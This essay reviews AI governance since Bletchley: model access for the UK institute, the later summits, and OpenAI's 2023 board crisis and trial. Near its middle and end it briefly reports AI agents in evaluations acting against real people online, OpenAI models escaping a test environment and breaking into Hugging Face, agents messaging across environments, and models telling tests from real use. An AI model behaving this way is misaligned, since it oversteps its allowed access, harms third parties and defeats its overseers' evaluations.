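Critics complained that the summit focused on speculative dangers and neglected people AI was already harming. More than a hundred unions, campaign groups and academics signed an open letter beforehand arguing that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had taken control of the conversation and would use it to get rules that protected its position. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from Bangalore, asked why most of the campaigners present came from the United States and Britain if the conversation was global.

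The organisers replied in the chair's summary that work on frontier risks did not rule out work on existing ones, and that participants wanted governments to tackle present harms with equal urgency. They pointed to pre-summit discussions with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and to an £80 million programme for AI development in Africa.

This answers the complaint about subject matter fairly well. Kak herself welcomed a late shift towards nearer-term risks, which is reflected in the declaration. It is a much weaker answer to Marda, because all the pre-summit partners the organisers named were British. The critics' case was also strengthened in February 2025, when the government renamed its institute and said it would not focus on bias, which had been among the priorities in its founding paper.

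### Access since Bletchley

In spring 2024, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) returned to the companies' promise in newsletter #34. It cited a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the British institute before release, and that only Google DeepMind had done so. The companies objected, among other things, that sharing models could leak trade secrets and delay launches. CAIS concluded that companies would not keep voluntary promises that conflicted with their business interests.

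A reader of the forum copy then asked where the promise was written down. One of the newsletter's writers looked again, rewrote the opening paragraph, and conceded that the labs had not broken any "specific concrete commitments released in writing", though they had probably broken the spirit of an informal agreement. This is a fairer reading than the one in #26, which left out how little written evidence there was.

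A committee of MPs took the harsher view. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that it found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, and that it asked the next government to name any company that had refused. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, said in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and that the leading companies were engaging seriously. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that by November it had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI, though that total does not show how many it tested before their public release.

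Access improved that autumn. The American institute had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August, and the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. But access remained uneven. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without showing it to the British institute first, then gave the institute early access to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 about the latest models from four other companies, the minister declined to give a "running commentary". The public therefore cannot check whether most of the promise has been kept.

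In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

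The institute cannot compel companies to cooperate. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models went public and with drawing top technical staff into government, but warns that it still depends on the companies' goodwill. In 2024, ministers promised a law to give it statutory powers. In October 2026, the institute wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

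### New names and current work

Both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the American change as a break with regulation imposed in the name of safety. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This may be the American centre, renamed again.

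The American centre focuses on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

The British institute still works on a wider range of topics. Its recent work includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people and a comparison of models' hacking skills. In that comparison, the best openly released models trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This shrinking gap matters for testing before release because nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

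Testing itself has also become dangerous. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring evaluations as they run. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

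### Bengio's reports and the later summits

Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts. The full report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may act too early on weak evidence or too late if they wait for proof. Newsletter #26 had used the Collingridge dilemma to explain a similar problem.

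The second report, published in February 2026, warned that models had become better at telling tests from real use, so evaluations before release could miss dangerous behaviour. Of the three Bletchley agreements, the one to commission these reports has been carried out most faithfully, perhaps because it required the least of governments and companies.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. On paper, this filled the gap that CAIS had found in the White House commitments of July 2023. Governments also agreed to link their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

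France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and public benefits. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected that the statement included too little on national security and global governance.

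India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and emphasized spreading the technology and its benefits to poorer countries. This broader agenda addressed part of Marda's complaint about Bletchley but left less room for the catastrophic risks that had prompted the first summit. Far more governments took part than the 28 in 2023. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

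## 17–22 November: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, and he returns

Fifteen days after the Bletchley summit ended, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who had attended it. Four days later he had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave the board. The directors gave almost no reasons at the time. Most of what the public now knows comes from a law firm's review and from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, brought against the company in 2024.

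### A board with one main power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money for large models. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. In #27, the Center for AI Safety pointed out that a recent rule change would raise this cap by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate the cap would double in under four years and pass 3,800 times the investment after twenty, so it would soon have limited very little.

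The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft had pledged $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The company's charter described this as a duty "to humanity", a line Fortune (2023) quoted during the crisis. The directors did not run the company. Their main power over it was to choose and dismiss its chief executive, and they relied on that same chief executive to tell them what was happening inside it.

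Four of the board's six members removed Altman: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Quora's chief executive, Adam D'Angelo; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The other two members were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had seen no chance of doing so until several other directors left and Altman's friends no longer had a clear majority.

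### The five days

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement, which OpenAI (2023) published on its website, gave no examples. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also said that Brockman would lose the chair but keep his job. He quit the same day.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, another executive, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from malfeasance or the company's financial, business or safety practices. Murati, whom the board had just promoted, tried to rehire Altman. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research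 team there.

On Monday most of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Early reports gave about 500 signatures, and Fortune (2023) reported 700. Later counts range from roughly 738, in Particle News, to more than 750, out of about 770 employees. Sutskever also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

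The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat. In messages OpenAI published on 29 November, he and Taylor confirmed the new board, promised an independent review and said Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

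### Why the board lost

No investor could outvote the directors, and no court had ordered them to back down. But the company they controlled depended on researchers who could quit and on computers that Microsoft could withdraw. Many employees also held shares that would have lost most of their value if the company collapsed.

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that he had never demanded Altman's return and had only tried to stabilise OpenAI. He also testified that Microsoft had prepared to hire Altman and other staff if necessary. Those preparations probably did more than a demand could have, because they made the staff's threat to leave believable by giving them somewhere to go together, with plenty of computing power.

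During the negotiations, Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company be destroyed would be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed this under oath and recalled that she had put it even more directly. The remark is a defensible reading of the directors' duty, because a charity meant to benefit humanity does not exist to keep a business alive. But letting the company be destroyed was a poor plan in November 2023, because most of the researchers would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could have overseen them. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would have been right, but that these were not among them.

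### What #27 told its readers

Issue #27, published on 7 December, explained the nonprofit's control clearly and got the main events right. It also reported that Altman had tried to play directors against each other to get Toner removed.

In October, Toner and two colleagues had published a paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They criticised OpenAI for speeding up the race with the release of ChatGPT and praised its rival Anthropic for delaying its model Claude. Altman confronted Toner about the paper. His annoyance is understandable, since she was a director of the company she was criticising, and even Sutskever testified that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate". Sutskever also said that he had at one point supported removing her. Her removal therefore had some support beyond Altman, though this does not settle whether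 Altman was honest with the other directors about it.

The newsletter wrongly said that Murati, like Brockman, "had resigned" within a few days. The board had replaced her with Shear as interim chief executive, but she had stayed at the company. Altman's message of 29 November, eight days before the issue came out, said that she would return to her role as chief technology officer. She did not leave OpenAI until September 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Perhaps the writers mistook the staff letter, in which Murati and others threatened to resign, for a resignation. They did not mention Shear, so a reader could not have worked out what had happened to Murati.

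On the day #27 appeared, Toner gave her first substantial account of the crisis. She said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

### The review and Toner's account

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the board's public statement accurately gave its reasons. It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman answer their concerns. In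 the firm's view, the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board took this as support for Altman, gave him back his board seat and said unanimously that he and Brockman were the right leaders. The review is good evidence, but it was not entirely independent, because the two directors who oversaw it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. The public has also seen only the summary. Sutskever has said he knows of no reason to doubt the two directors' independence.

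In May 2024 Toner explained the decision more fully, saying that Altman always had an innocent-sounding explanation when the board raised a concern, and that after years of this all four directors decided they could not believe what he told them. She also said that after her paper came out, he lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

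### Sutskever's memo and the merger call

On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he had written for the three outside directors in 2023. It opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever wrote it because the directors had asked him for evidence, probably through D'Angelo. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

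Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, though he named several of them in the memo as worth speaking to. As far as he knew, no other director had spoken to them either. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

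Sutskever also revealed that on the weekend after the dismissal the board had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's leaders expressed "excitement" on a call but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* also reported their excitement. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner publicly disputed this, writing that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with his memory of the others' support, though Sutskever had said he did not know which side approached the other first.

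### The trial

Musk's case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission, and his lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal to attack Altman's honesty.

In recorded testimony, Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and that he was "creating chaos". She also confirmed under oath the accusation Sutskever had taken from her, that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had excused a new model from review by the company's deployment safety board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). Yet she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared the company would fall apart (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*,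 2026).

Toner said there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern in Altman's behaviour concerning his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley gave much the same reasons and added that senior managers had complained about him. She told the court of "repeated crisis events" and a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

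Sutskever testified in person. He confirmed the memo and said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to protect the company, though he had said in his deposition that he was not worried about his shares that weekend. The stake also makes his criticism of Altman more credible, since damage to OpenAI would cost him money.

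Altman rejected the accusations. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said. He blamed some of the trouble on misunderstandings, criticised how the directors had handled his removal and called the episode an "incredible betrayal". He told the jury he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

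On 18 May the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the board or whether the directors had been right to fire him.

### Safety, trust or a badly run board?

There is little evidence that the directors dismissed Altman because OpenAI was building something dangerous or moving too fast, as many people assumed in November 2023. WilmerHale ruled this out, and Shear said at the time that he had checked before taking the job and found that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

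But safety was still relevant. If Murati's account is right, Altman misled her about a safety review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's other red flags. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, argued that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He assumed facts that Altman disputes, but the principle is sound for a nonprofit whose mission is safe AI. WilmerHale's finding is consistent with this evidence if the directors worried less about any particular model than about whether Altman would tell them the truth about OpenAI's models.

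Loss of trust is the best explanation of why the directors acted. They gave that reason on the day, WilmerHale accepted it, and all three departing directors have since repeated it under oath. There is less independent evidence for it than the number of witnesses suggests, because so much of the memo came from Murati. But Toner and McCauley could also draw on their own years of dealing with Altman. Shivon Zilis, an earlier director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board. She has close ties to Musk, the father of four of her children.

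The decision failed because the process was bad. The directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company, and Sutskever had thought the staff would not feel strongly either way. The board appointed an interim chief executive who wanted Altman back. It also gave employees and investors no examples of what Altman had done while both groups were deciding whether to leave.

The board had a good reason for some of its secrecy. If Altman was already trying to remove Toner, as she says, the directors might have lost their majority during a slow inquiry with advance notice. This does not excuse their silence after the vote, when he could no longer prevent his dismissal. They could also have spoken to the people named in Sutskever's memo, though each conversation would have raised the risk of a leak.

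### The nonprofit's powers since 2025

OpenAI changed its structure on 28 October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The pressure to change came partly from investors, who had put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company.

| | November 2023 | Since October 2025 |
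|---|---|---|
| The business | For-profit company with capped returns | Public benefit corporation with ordinary shares |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | 26% at the time of the change, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Nonprofit's control | Chose and dismissed the chief executive | Appoints and can replace the company's directors |
| Power over new models | Through the chief executive | Its safety committee can halt a release |

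A public benefit corporation must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the company's shares but controls it through special voting rights, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the most useful new power. Under OpenAI's own framework, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe to release. An agreement with California lets the committee stop a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The directors had no such limited remedy in 2023, and removing Altman put the whole company at risk. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested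 delays to models and met no resistance.

Its independence is less certain. Altman is one of the Foundation's 11 directors, and D'Angelo is the only one left of the four who dismissed him. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, and this conflict is the central complaint in the critical *OpenAI Report Card*. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

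Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The group also asks what the committee knew before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents from separate test environments messaging each other as early as May. The committee is overseeing the investigation. When the group published its review in September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures.
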